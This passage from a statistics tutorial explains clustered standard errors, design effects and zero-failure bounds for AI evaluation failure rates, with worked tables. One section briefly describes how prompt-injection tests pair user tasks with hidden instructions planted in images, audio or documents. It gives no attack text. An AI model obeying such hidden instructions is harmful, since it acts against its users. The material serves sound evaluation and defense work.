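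A stratum is a part of the test whose share the builders fix in advance. Suppose the brief for the invented set had asked for 30 seeds about fraud and 30 about self-harm, and 27 of the 36 failing renderings were about fraud. The failure rate would be 6% for fraud and 2% for self-harm. Outcomes would then be slightly more alike within a category than across the file, so an analyst might conclude that the test has two clusters.

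The correct calculation measures how much the seeds vary within each harm category, then combines the two results according to the categories' shares of the test. A new test to the same brief would again have 30 seeds about fraud and 30 about self-harm, so the gap between the categories would not make its rate vary. Treating the two categories as clusters gives a standard error of 2 percentage points for the overall rate. Because that standard error rests on only two values, the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side, giving 4% plus or minus 25 points. This interval describes how much the rate would vary if each new test drew two harm categories at random from a larger collection.

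*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Abadie and colleagues for the rule that whether to cluster depends on how the units were sampled and how treatments were assigned, and that correlation within groups is not enough by itself. To make a claim about harm categories in general, including ones the test omits, the tester would have to treat the categories as the sample, and two categories could hardly support such a claim.

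Qiu shows that the mistake can look convincing. Qiu sorted the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, which has no record of which problems share a source, into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and treated the cells as if they were clusters. In the first design, each simulated test took all the problems from 12 of the cells, so the mix of subjects and difficulty changed from test to test. Pilot data gave an intraclass correlation, a measure of how alike outcomes are within a group, of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. From this, the standard formula for clustering predicted that scores would vary 3.14 times as much as with a fixed mix, and the measured figure was 2.87. Widening the intervals by the same formula raised the share that contained the true score from 58% to 95%.

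These results cannot show that the problems in a cell share sources, because the formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. Here the extra variation came from drawing more hard problems in some simulated tests and more easy ones in others. In the second design, where every simulated test had the same mix, ordinary intervals that ignored the cells contained the true score 99% of the time. Qiu recommends fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then measuring the correlation within whatever groups still vary from one test to the next.

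The 12 software repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, are a less clear case. Differences between repositories explained 3.4% of the variance in outcomes for the median AI system, but only 1.2% after Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, so most of the apparent repository effect was due to difficulty.

### Items that belong to two clusters

Union-find assumes that each item has one source, or at least that all its sources belong in the same cluster. This assumption fails for crossed designs, in which testers combine two lists. A common example is a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in a document, picture or recording that the model processes while doing a task for its user. Testers pair a list of user tasks with a list of hidden instructions. Two items may fail together because they share a task that makes the model more vulnerable to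 injection, or because they share a persuasive instruction.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, built such a test for images, audio and video. For each medium, they inserted 75 hidden instructions into 1,000 existing items, so each instruction occurs about 13 times. The 1,000 audio items use only 167 recordings, because several questions can be about the same recording. Each audio item therefore belongs to a group of about six that share a recording and a group of about 13 that share an instruction. Linking items that share either would almost certainly join the whole file into one cluster.

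Hong and colleagues had already tested the same 1,000 items per medium with simpler hidden instructions. They call the two sets paired evaluations, not independent samples, so counting them together as 2,000 items would be a mistake.

Two-way clustering accounts for both kinds of similarity without merging the groups. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) writes Miller's clustered standard error as a sum over pairs of items, which makes the extension easy to follow. Each item's deviation is its outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) minus the overall failure rate. The sum adds the products of the deviations for every pair of items in the same cluster, including each item with itself. Two items that fail together contribute a positive amount. Dividing the sum by *n*² gives the variance of the rate. As a shortcut, the products within a cluster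 can be summed by squaring the cluster's total deviation.

With two kinds of cluster, the sum should include every pair that shares a task or an instruction. Adding the sum for tasks (*A*) to the sum for instructions (*B*) counts each item's product with itself twice, so one copy (*C*) has to come off:

variance = (*A* + *B* − *C*) / *n*².

Here is a test of five tasks and five instructions, in which 1 marks a failure:

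| | Instruction 1 | Instruction 2 | Instruction 3 | Instruction 4 | Instruction 5 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The failure rate is 10/25, or 40%, so each task and each instruction would have two failures if failures were spread evenly. The tasks' total deviations are 2, 1, −1, −1 and −1, and their squares add up to *A* = 8. The instructions' total deviations are 3, 0, 0, −1 and −2, so *B* = 14. Each of the ten failures has a deviation of 0.6 and each of the 15 passes has a deviation of −0.4, so *C* = 10 × 0.36 + 15 × 0.16 = 6.

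| Grouping | Sum | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None (25 independent items) | 6 | 9.8 points |
| By task | 8 | 11.3 points |
| By instruction | 14 | 15.0 points |
| By task and instruction | 8 + 14 − 6 = 16 | 16.0 points |

Clustering by task alone would miss most of the problem, because the failures depend more on the instruction. The example is too small for real use because a variance estimated from five groups is very rough. The formula can even give a negative variance. For example, if each task had failed exactly once, each time on a different instruction, *A* and *B* would both be zero and *C* would be 4. A cautious analyst would then use the largest of the other three standard errors.

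The second grouping does not always matter. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models an economics exam and collected 45,402 answers to 60 tasks. The standard error of its main result is 0.0256 when clustered by task and 0.0267 when clustered by both task and model, a difference of 4%.

An alternative is a crossed random-effects model, which estimates one variance for tasks and another for instructions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes short code for fitting one. Unlike the sum over pairs, such a model usually assumes that similarity is the same within every cluster. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, disagreement between the two methods suggests that some clusters are much more uniform than others.

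Many templated sets are crossed too, including the invented one, where "Keep it short." appears with all 60 seeds. Whether this calls for a second clustering again depends on what is fixed. If the claim covers only these openers, roles and closing lines, as in the worked example, they are fixed like the harm categories, and clustering by seed is enough. If the two openers stood for all the ways users might begin, they would be a sample of two, which is too small to estimate much from. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when a request looks like a test, similarly treats its paraphrases as fixed. It clusters its 1,680 trials by item, with only 20 items, and includes the paraphrase version as a fixed term in the regression.

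### When one study uses several rules

An analyst should write down the grouping rule next to the number of clusters, because the number means little without it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice can start to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The stated unit of analysis is a prompt together with its paraphrases and all the answers to it. In practice, three sets of measurements identified that unit in three ways:

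| Measurement | How items were grouped | Before grouping | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first training step | Prompt number, ignoring a suffix that marks variants | 195 rows | 75 |
| Effect of removing or adding a feature of the model | Number assigned when the question set was built | 2,100 graded answers | 83 |
| Effect of mixing several kinds of bad advice | Exact text of the prompt, after removing questions close to the training topics | 134 rows | 52 |

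The first rule puts two paraphrases of a question into one cluster, while a rule based on exact text would put them into two. Adding 75, 83 and 52 to get 210 clusters would therefore mix different units and might count some questions twice. Nadaf states that the counts cannot be added and gives no pooled sample size.

The choice of unit also changed one of the conclusions. Nadaf tested whether an edit to the model could remove the harmful tendency without equally damaging its ability to write as a bad character. Any difference below 0.4 standard deviations would count as negligible, a limit set before the test. The whole interval for the difference lay within that limit when computed over 195 rows, but not when computed over the 75 clusters. The paper therefore no longer claims that any difference must be small, only that the test failed to find one.

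## Computing the effective sample size of a failure rate

For a claim about new requests, the 900 distinct renderings in the invented set, which come from 60 seeds, provide about as much information as 136 independent items. This figure depends mostly on how similar the outcomes are within each seed.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. For pass-or-fail results it has a simple form. Let *p* be the failure rate, and let *q* be the chance that an item fails when another item from its cluster has failed. Then

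ρ = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Two items from one cluster both fail with probability *pq*, whereas two independent items would both fail with probability *p*². The difference, *p*(*q* − *p*), is the covariance of the two outcomes. Dividing it by the variance of a single outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), gives the formula.

In the invented set, *q* is 42% and *p* is 4%, so ρ is 0.38/0.96, or about 0.40.

The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the test set. A model that declines some topics and answers others, however the user phrases the request, will have a high ρ. On the same test set, ρ will be low for a model whose behaviour depends mainly on phrasing. An analyst who tests several models therefore needs to estimate ρ for each.

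### The design effect

Suppose there are *J* clusters of *m* items each, so *n* = *Jm* items in total. Every outcome has variance *v*, and any two outcomes in the same cluster have covariance ρ*v*.

1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A cluster has *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its total is *mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*v*, which equals *mv*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).
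2. The clusters are independent, so the variances of their totals add up to *nv*(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).
3. The failure rate is the grand total divided by *n*, so its variance is that sum divided by *n*²:

variance of the rate = (*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the variance for *n* independent items. The second is the design effect. Dividing the item count by it gives the effective sample size:

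effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

At ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and the effective size is the item count. At ρ = 1, the design effect is *m* and the effective size is *n*/*m* = *J*, the cluster count. For ρ between 0 and 1, each rendering added to every cluster increases the effective size by less than the one before, and the effective size never exceeds *J*/ρ. With 60 seeds and ρ = 0.40, that limit is 150. Fifteen renderings per seed give an effective size of 136, and all 32 would give 143.

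A very small ρ can still matter in a very large cluster. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) considers a case that treats all the human votes comparing two models as a single cluster. A comparison that needs 1,051 independent votes would need 1,174 at ρ = 0.0001. At ρ = 0.001 no number of votes would be enough, because the effective sample size of one cluster cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 independent votes.

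### Estimating ρ by analysis of variance

The calculation from pairs is quick, but the standard estimate comes from a one-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in outcomes into between-seed and within-seed parts. Each failing rendering counts as 1 and each passing one as 0.

To calculate the part between seeds, the analyst subtracts the overall 4% from each seed's failure rate, squares the difference, multiplies by 15 and adds up the results over the seeds. The part within seeds is the sum of *k*(15 − *k*)/15 over the seeds, where *k* is the number of failures in a seed. The worst seed, with ten failures, contributes 3.33, and a seed without failures contributes nothing. The analyst then divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences in it.

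| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between seeds | 15.09 | 60 − 1 = 59 | 0.2558 |
| Within seeds | 19.47 | 60 × 14 = 840 | 0.0232 |

The mean square within seeds estimates *v*(1 − ρ), the variance left once the seed is known. The mean square between seeds estimates that same quantity plus *m* times ρ*v*, the variance due to the seeds. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by 15 gives (0.2558 − 0.0232)/15 = 0.0155 for the variance due to the seeds. The total variance of an outcome is then 0.0155 + 0.0232 = 0.0387, and ρ is the seeds' share of it:

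ρ = 0.0155 / 0.0387 = 0.40.

The design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.40 = 6.6, and the effective sample size is 900/6.6, or about 136. Using 136 in place of 900 in the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.68 percentage points.

The estimate of ρ is sometimes slightly negative, usually because the true value is close to zero and the seeds happened to be more alike than expected by chance. Analysts then commonly set the estimate to zero so that the design effect does not fall below 1.

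### The clustered standard error

The clustered standard error uses each cluster's total deviation, as in the example of tasks and instructions, so it doesn't need the design effect's assumption that ρ is the same for all clusters. At the overall rate, a seed with 15 renderings would have 15 × 0.04 = 0.6 failures, so the worst seed deviates by 9.4 and a seed with no failures by −0.6.

| Failures in the seed | Seeds | Deviation | Squared | Contribution |
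|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9.4 | 88.36 | 88.36 |
| 9 | 1 | 8.4 | 70.56 | 70.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.4 | 29.16 | 29.16 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 11.56 | 11.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 52 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 18.72 |
| Total | 60 | | | 226.40 |

The clustered standard error is √226.40/900 = 0.0167, or 1.67 points. Because the seeds are independent, the variance of the overall total is the sum of the variances of the seed totals. Each squared deviation estimates one of those variances, including the effect of any correlation within the seed. A single squared deviation is a very poor estimate, but the sum over many seeds estimates the overall variance reasonably well. Many programs also multiply the variance by *J*/(*J* − 1), which raises the standard error here to 1.69 points.

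When the clusters are equal in size, a spreadsheet is enough to compute the standard error. The failure rates of the 60 seeds have a standard deviation of 13.1 points, and dividing that by √60 gives the same standard error of 1.69 points.

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 900 independent renderings | 0.65 points | 2.7% to 5.3% |
| Renderings clustered by seed | 1.67 points | 0.7% to 7.3% |

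The clustered interval is about 2.6 times as wide. A developer who had promised a failure rate below 6% could cite the narrower interval as proof, but not the clustered one.

The clustered standard error also accounts for exact repeats. Copying every line of the file would give the simple formula 1,800 rows and lower its standard error from 0.65 to 0.46 points. The clustered standard error would stay at 1.67 points, because each cluster's deviation would double along with the row count.

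For the failure rate on new wordings of the same 60 seeds, only the variation within seeds contributes to the standard error, which is √(0.0232/900), or 0.51 percentage points. This is smaller than the standard error for 900 independent renderings. The same results therefore give an interval of 3.0% to 5.0% for new wordings and 0.7% to 7.3% for new requests.

Two seeds account for 70% of the total in the table of deviations, so the standard error is uncertain. Without the worst seed, the failure rate would have been 2.9%, ρ would have been 0.32 and the standard error would have been 1.32 points. The method gets worse as fewer seeds fail, and if none fail it gives an interval of zero width.

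### Clusters of unequal size

When the clusters differ in size, the derivation of the design effect works as before, except that the number of ordered pairs is now the sum of *m*(*m* − 1) over the clusters. The result is

design effect = 1 + (Σ*m*²/Σ*m* − 1)ρ.

The calculation uses Σ*m*²/Σ*m*, the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen item belongs to, instead of the plain average cluster size. The two can differ widely. For example, if 91 of 100 items come from one seed and the other nine come from nine different seeds, the average cluster has ten items, but Σ*m*²/Σ*m* is (91² + 9)/100 = 82.9 because most items are in the cluster of 91.

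At ρ = 1 the effective sample size is therefore 100/82.9, or 1.2, although there are ten clusters. The failure rate is then almost entirely the result for one seed. Using the average cluster size of ten would give 10 instead. At ρ = 0.4 the formula gives 3.0, while using the average cluster size would give 22.

Bayizere's set of medical complaints has this problem, because one of its nine sentences supplies half of the rows. If all renderings of each sentence got the same result, the set's effective sample size would be at most 3.6.

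In the analysis of variance, the divisor that isolates the variance due to the seeds changes from 15 to (*n* − Σ*m*²/*n*)/(*J* − 1), which is never larger than the plain average size. An analyst who writes the code by hand needs this divisor to estimate ρ and a separate average cluster size to convert ρ into a design effect. The clustered standard error only requires calculating each cluster's expected number of failures from that cluster's own size.

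### Weighting by row or by seed

When clusters differ in size, there are also two possible failure rates. Dividing all failures by all renderings weights every rendering equally, so a seed with more variants counts for more. Averaging the seeds' own failure rates weights every seed equally.

Suppose someone expands the worst seed of the invented set from 15 renderings to 150, and the model still fails on two-thirds of them. The file now has 126 failures among 1,035 renderings, or 12.2%, although the model has not changed. The average over seeds is still 4.0%. Both figures are correct, but 12.2% is the failure rate for a random rendering from this file, while 4.0% is the rate for a random wording of a random seed.

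Averaging over seeds is usually right for a claim about new requests of the same kind, because the number of variants tends to depend on how many values someone put in a slot. An unweighted failure rate over the rows of MLCommons' v0.5 benchmark would mostly describe the hate category, which has 14% of the sentence fragments but 63% of the test items. Weighting by row makes more sense if the number of variants reflects how often users make each request.

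If the size of a seed has nothing to do with how often the model fails on it, both averages estimate the same rate and the choice affects only precision. For the 100 items with one seed of 91, the effective sample sizes are:

| ρ | Weighted by row | Weighted by seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 0.4 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10 |

Weighting by seed wastes most of the data when the variants are independent, but very little when ρ is high. Weighting by row can waste nearly all the data. If the two rates differ noticeably, an analyst should report both, because the gap means the heavily expanded seeds are unusually hard or easy for the model.

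### What published tests have measured

Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
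| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The design effect in the last column is the square of the ratio and can be used to calculate ρ. MGSM has exactly ten versions of each problem, so ρ is (3.5 − 1)/9, or 0.28, and the 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones. For DROP and RACE-H, the average cluster size gives upper limits on ρ of about 0.54 and 0.1. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage and a low ρ, so clustering hardly widens its interval. DROP has about sixteen per passage, and its ordinary interval is less than a third as wide as it should be.

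The translations in MGSM are the most like paraphrases in a safety test of the three. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends clustering on the "unit of randomization", which is whatever the builders selected independently. In MGSM, that unit is the math problem.

In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) published both kinds of interval for a safety test. They wrote 60 harmless requests that an AI agent could carry out either legally or illegally under EU law, such as tasks involving personal data, and expanded them to 600 by rewording. Seven models attempted each request ten times. The legality rate is the share of attempts in which the model's tool calls contained nothing illegal, so it is one minus a failure rate.

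| Model | Legality rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Clustered 95% interval | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1 to 64.5 | 46.1 to 64.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 49.5 to 55.9 | 44.5 to 60.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 45.7 to 53.2 | 40.2 to 58.8 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 42.8 to 48.1 | 37.4 to 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 42.1 to 48.2 | 36.2 to 54.1 | 2.9 |
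| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 40.6% | 37.3 to 44.0 | 32.3 to 49.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 34.6 to 41.7 | 29.0 to 47.3 | 2.6 |

The ordinary interval for Gemini is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the clustered one and nearly three times as wide as the other ordinary intervals. For the other six models, clustering widens the interval by a factor of 2.5 to 3.0. If the clusters are the 60 originals with ten variants each, the largest possible factor is √10, or 3.2. The observed factors would then correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and the 600 requests would carry about as much information as 65 to 100 independent ones. These figures are approximate because Lichkovski and colleagues dropped attempts in which the model did not call the necessary tool, which left only about 30% of attempts in the worst category.

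Rewording therefore added much less information than the increase from 60 to 600 suggests. Accounting for clustering also makes the ranking of Qwen3 8B and Kimi K2 less certain, because their ordinary intervals do not overlap but their clustered intervals overlap by almost nine points.

The main conclusion of *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) held after clustering, but many of the details did not. The paper studied image requests that look harmless to outsiders but carry an offensive or threatening meaning in one region, for example through a local hate symbol. The team collected 1,452 documented cases, which they call harm vectors, and had a language model write 10,709 prompts from them. Another model then scored each prompt for harm from 0 to 10, once with knowledge of the region and once without.

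Knowing the region raised the score by 0.82 points on average across prompts. Jang and colleagues then grouped the prompts into 1,410 clusters by the written explanation of why they are harmful, and averaged within each cluster. The mean increase across clusters was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.86. The first average gives each prompt equal weight and the second gives each cluster equal weight, so their closeness shows that the result doesn't depend on a few heavily expanded cases.

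A related measure compares the region's own judge with judges from the other five regions. Accounting for clustering widened its interval from 0.82–0.87 to 0.77–0.88, roughly doubling the width, but the effect was so large that the conclusion did not change. Across the 60 combinations of region and type of harm, the effect was significant in 42 when prompts were treated as independent, but in only 23 after accounting for clustering. Hate in East Asia, where 251 prompts came from 34 clusters, was among those that lost significance.

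Clustering has almost no effect on the standard error when almost every cluster has one item. Chatbot Arena is a website where users type their own prompts, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Lee clustered the votes by prompt for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and the median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard error was 1.000. More than 99.9% of the clusters for a given pair held a single vote, and when *m* = 1 the design effect is 1 for any ρ.

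The Arena result does not show that votes on the same prompt are independent, because the data contained hardly any such votes. Clustering by prompt number also does not account for several votes by one user or for different users asking nearly the same thing. The result therefore does not justify using the simple formula for a templated test with 60 seeds.

### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. If both models answered the same test items, the analyst can subtract the new model's outcome from the old model's on each item. The difference is 1 where only the old model failed, −1 where only the new one failed and 0 where both had the same result. The mean difference is the gap between the two failure rates, and the analyst computes its clustered standard error from cluster totals as before.

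Using the per-item differences between two models' scores usually reduces the standard error, because models tend to fail on the same items. Anthropic reports that frontier models' scores on individual questions correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular tests. Some papers write this correlation between models as ρ. A high correlation between models makes a comparison more precise, while a high correlation within clusters makes it less precise.

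The design effect now depends on the correlation between differences within a cluster, which can be much higher or lower than either model's own ρ. Suppose two new models, B and C, are each run on the invented test. Both pass every rendering that the old model passed and nine of the 36 that it failed, so each has a failure rate of 3.0%. B's nine improvements are spread over seven seeds, with two in each of two seeds and one in each of the other five. C's are all in the seed where the old model failed nine renderings.

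| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the failure rate | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Standard error, renderings independent | 0.33 points | 0.33 points |
| ρ of the differences | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Clustered standard error | 0.38 points | 0.99 points |
| 95% interval for the reduction | 0.3 to 1.7 | −0.9 to 2.9 |

The evidence that B is better on new requests is fairly good, even though the interval for the old model's failure rate runs from 0.7% to 7.3%. Comparing separate intervals for B and the old model would have hidden this evidence. C may have learned to handle only one request, and its interval is rough because it depends on a single seed. An analyst who ignored the clusters would have found B's and C's improvements equally convincing.

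Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. Four pairs needed more questions than MMLU-Pro has when the questions were treated as independent, and six did when the questions were clustered by subject.

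The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. The gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and ρ for the differences was only 0.036. But the average subject has 859 questions, so the design effect was 31.5 and the required number of questions rose to 13,621. For most pairs of models the increase was much smaller, with a median design effect of 1.88. Kotawala used the average subject size, which understates the design effect when subjects differ in size.

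The figure of 13,621 assumes that the test grows by adding subjects of the same size, to about 16 in total. Writing another 1,600 questions on the same subjects would not be enough. With 14 subjects and a ρ of 0.036, the effective sample size cannot exceed 14/0.036, or about 390, and the comparison needs 432.

The subjects, like harm categories, are strata if a new edition of the test would keep the same 14 subjects in the same proportions. In that case, the correction overstates the uncertainty. Kotawala presents the analysis as a sensitivity check, and the choice of groups affects the result. Random groups brought the number of pairs with too few questions back to four, while grouping the questions by four levels of difficulty raised it to all nine.

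## Putting bounds on a rate when failures or clusters are few

Suppose a newer model passes all 1,200 rows of the invented set. The clustered standard error is then zero, and the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. This interval is too narrow, because a model that fails on one request in a thousand would often pass every row too. An analyst can still put an upper bound on the true failure rate, but the bound depends on how many independent items the 1,200 rows are equivalent to.

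### The bound for independent items

If the true failure rate is *p*, a model passes *n* independent items in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

At any higher rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This 95% bound is one-sided because it limits the rate only from above.

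Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is easy to work out mentally. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| What the analyst counts | *n* | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,200 | 0.249% | 0.250% |
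| Distinct renderings | 900 | 0.332% | 0.333% |
| Seeds | 60 | 4.87% | 5.00% |

The first line wrongly counts the 300 repeated texts as new evidence. The second line would be correct if the renderings of a seed were independent.

The third line needs no assumption about how alike the renderings are. At worst, a seed with any failing rendering fails on all of them, so the average failure rate cannot exceed the chance that a seed has at least one failing rendering. The 60 clean seeds limit that chance, and therefore the failure rate, to 4.9%. The drawback is that fifteen clean renderings of a seed tighten the bound no more than one would.

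The gap can be just as wide for published tests. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, with no failures. But HarmBench reports only 58 unique behaviours in AdvBench, and 58 items with no failures give a bound of 5.0%. The bound also falls slowly as a test grows. By Kaur's figures, it takes 299 independent items to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 0.1%.

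### A failure rate for each cluster

For the newer model, the truth probably lies between 0.33% and 4.9%. The beta-binomial model is a common way to find a figure in between. It assumes that the results arise in two steps:

1. Each seed gets its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is *p*, the overall failure rate.
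2. Each rendering of the seed then fails independently with that seed's rate.

The intraclass correlation ρ determines how widely the seeds' failure rates spread. All seeds have almost the same rate when ρ is near 0, and almost every seed either always fails or never does when ρ is near 1. The rates follow a Beta(*pd*, (1 − *p*)*d*) distribution, where *p* is the mean failure rate and *d* = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

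The chance of a clean seed follows from the model one rendering at a time. The first rendering fails with probability *p*. If it passes, the seed is more likely to be one of the safe ones, so the second is less likely to fail. After *i* passes, the chance that the next rendering fails is

*p* × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + *i*ρ).

At ρ = 0.4, this is *p* for the first rendering, 0.6*p* for the second, 0.43*p* for the third and about 0.1*p* for the fifteenth. Multiplying the fifteen chances of passing gives the chance of a clean seed, and raising that to the 60th power gives the chance of a clean run. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run is 5%, which a short program computes as 1.2%.

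An analyst can check this by hand. The fifteen multipliers (1, 0.6, 0.43 and so on) add up to 4.1, so at low failure rates a clean seed counts as about 4.1 independent items. Sixty clean seeds count as 246, and 3/246 is 1.2%.

Under the same model, clustering makes it much more likely that a test will show no failures by luck. If the true failure rate were 1%, a test of 900 independent renderings would have no failures about 0.012% of the time. With 60 clusters of 15, that chance rises to 8.5% at ρ = 0.4 and 55% at ρ = 1.

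### Why the effective sample size gives a different bound

A quicker method is to put the effective sample size into the binomial formula. With ρ = 0.4, the 900 renderings have an effective size of 136, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/136), or 2.2%. This is almost twice the beta-binomial bound, although both calculations use the same ρ.

The two methods use different averages to summarise how failures bunch within seeds. The older model failed on 36 renderings in eight seeds, so a failing seed had 4.5 failures on average. But most of the failures were in the worst seeds, so a failing rendering's seed had 6.9 failures on average. The variance of the failure rate, and so the design effect, depends on the 6.9 figure because large bunches change the rate most. The 4.5 figure determines how many seeds the failures are spread over, and so the chance of a run with no failures.

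In the beta-binomial model at low failure rates and ρ = 0.4, these averages are 3.65 and 6.6. Dividing 900 by them gives 246 and 136, the sample sizes used for the two bounds.

*Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* presents two ways to account for clustering. One uses a beta-binomial model, which specifies the whole distribution of results within a cluster. The other inflates the binomial variance by a design effect and leaves the distribution of cluster rates unspecified. The second approach assumes less, but a mean and a variance do not determine how often a test will show no failures.

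The beta-binomial bound therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. If most seeds never fail and the rest each fail on about 40% of their renderings, the intraclass correlation is again 0.4, but the bound rises to 2.0%. The beta distribution gives a lower bound because it includes many seeds with small failure rates, which tend to produce one or two failures and so make a clean run less likely. No pattern of seed rates with ρ = 0.4 can raise the bound much above 2.2%, because the average number of failures in a failing seed never exceeds the average weighted by failures, so the quick method is close to the worst case for a clean run.

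Kaur nevertheless advises against computing the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval from an effective sample size. The interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, but an effective sample size is usually not a whole number and is not a count of trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal counts together with a second interval that models the clustering, such as a beta-binomial one.

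The advice is right that a bound of 2.2% should not be called "exact". But giving readers 2.2%, marked as approximate, is better than giving them only the nominal bound of 0.33%. Kaur's second interval is the important one, and calculating it requires a value for ρ.

### Borrowing ρ

A run without failures cannot supply that value. The outcomes do not vary within seeds or between them, so the analysis of variance ends in zero divided by zero. Any ρ from 0 to 1 is compatible with the results, and the choice matters a great deal:

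| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Binomial formula with the effective size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| 0.1 | 0.54% | 0.80% |
| 0.2 | 0.75% | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The most natural source for the newer model is the older model's run on the same test, which gave 0.40. This is only a reasonable guess, because the newer model's failures may depend on phrasing more strongly or more weakly than the older model's did.

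The similarity within a cluster, ρ, can vary widely between models. Among the 129 AI systems that Qiu compared on SWE-bench Verified, the middle 90% of values for similarity within a software repository ran from 0.007 to 0.073, a tenfold range. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The estimate is still imprecise with a pilot of that size. With pilots of 15 questions on GSM-Symbolic, the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0.66 to 0.85.

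Published values of ρ from a similar test are a weaker substitute. The results of *EU-Agent-Bench* correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, which would put the newer model's bound between 1.8% and 3.7%. An analyst with no good source for ρ can use the 4.9% bound from counting seeds.

### Why intervals are too narrow with few clusters

When a test has some failures but few clusters, the clustered standard error is positive but tends to be too small.

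With few clusters, the estimated variance of the failure rate tends to be too small, partly because the analyst doesn't know the true rate and measures each cluster's deviation from the observed rate instead. The observed rate is an average of the same clusters, so it lies closer to them than the true rate does. If the clusters are of equal size, multiplying the variance by *J*/(*J* − 1), where *J* is the number of clusters, corrects for this. The correction raises the variance by less than 2% with 60 clusters but doubles it with two.

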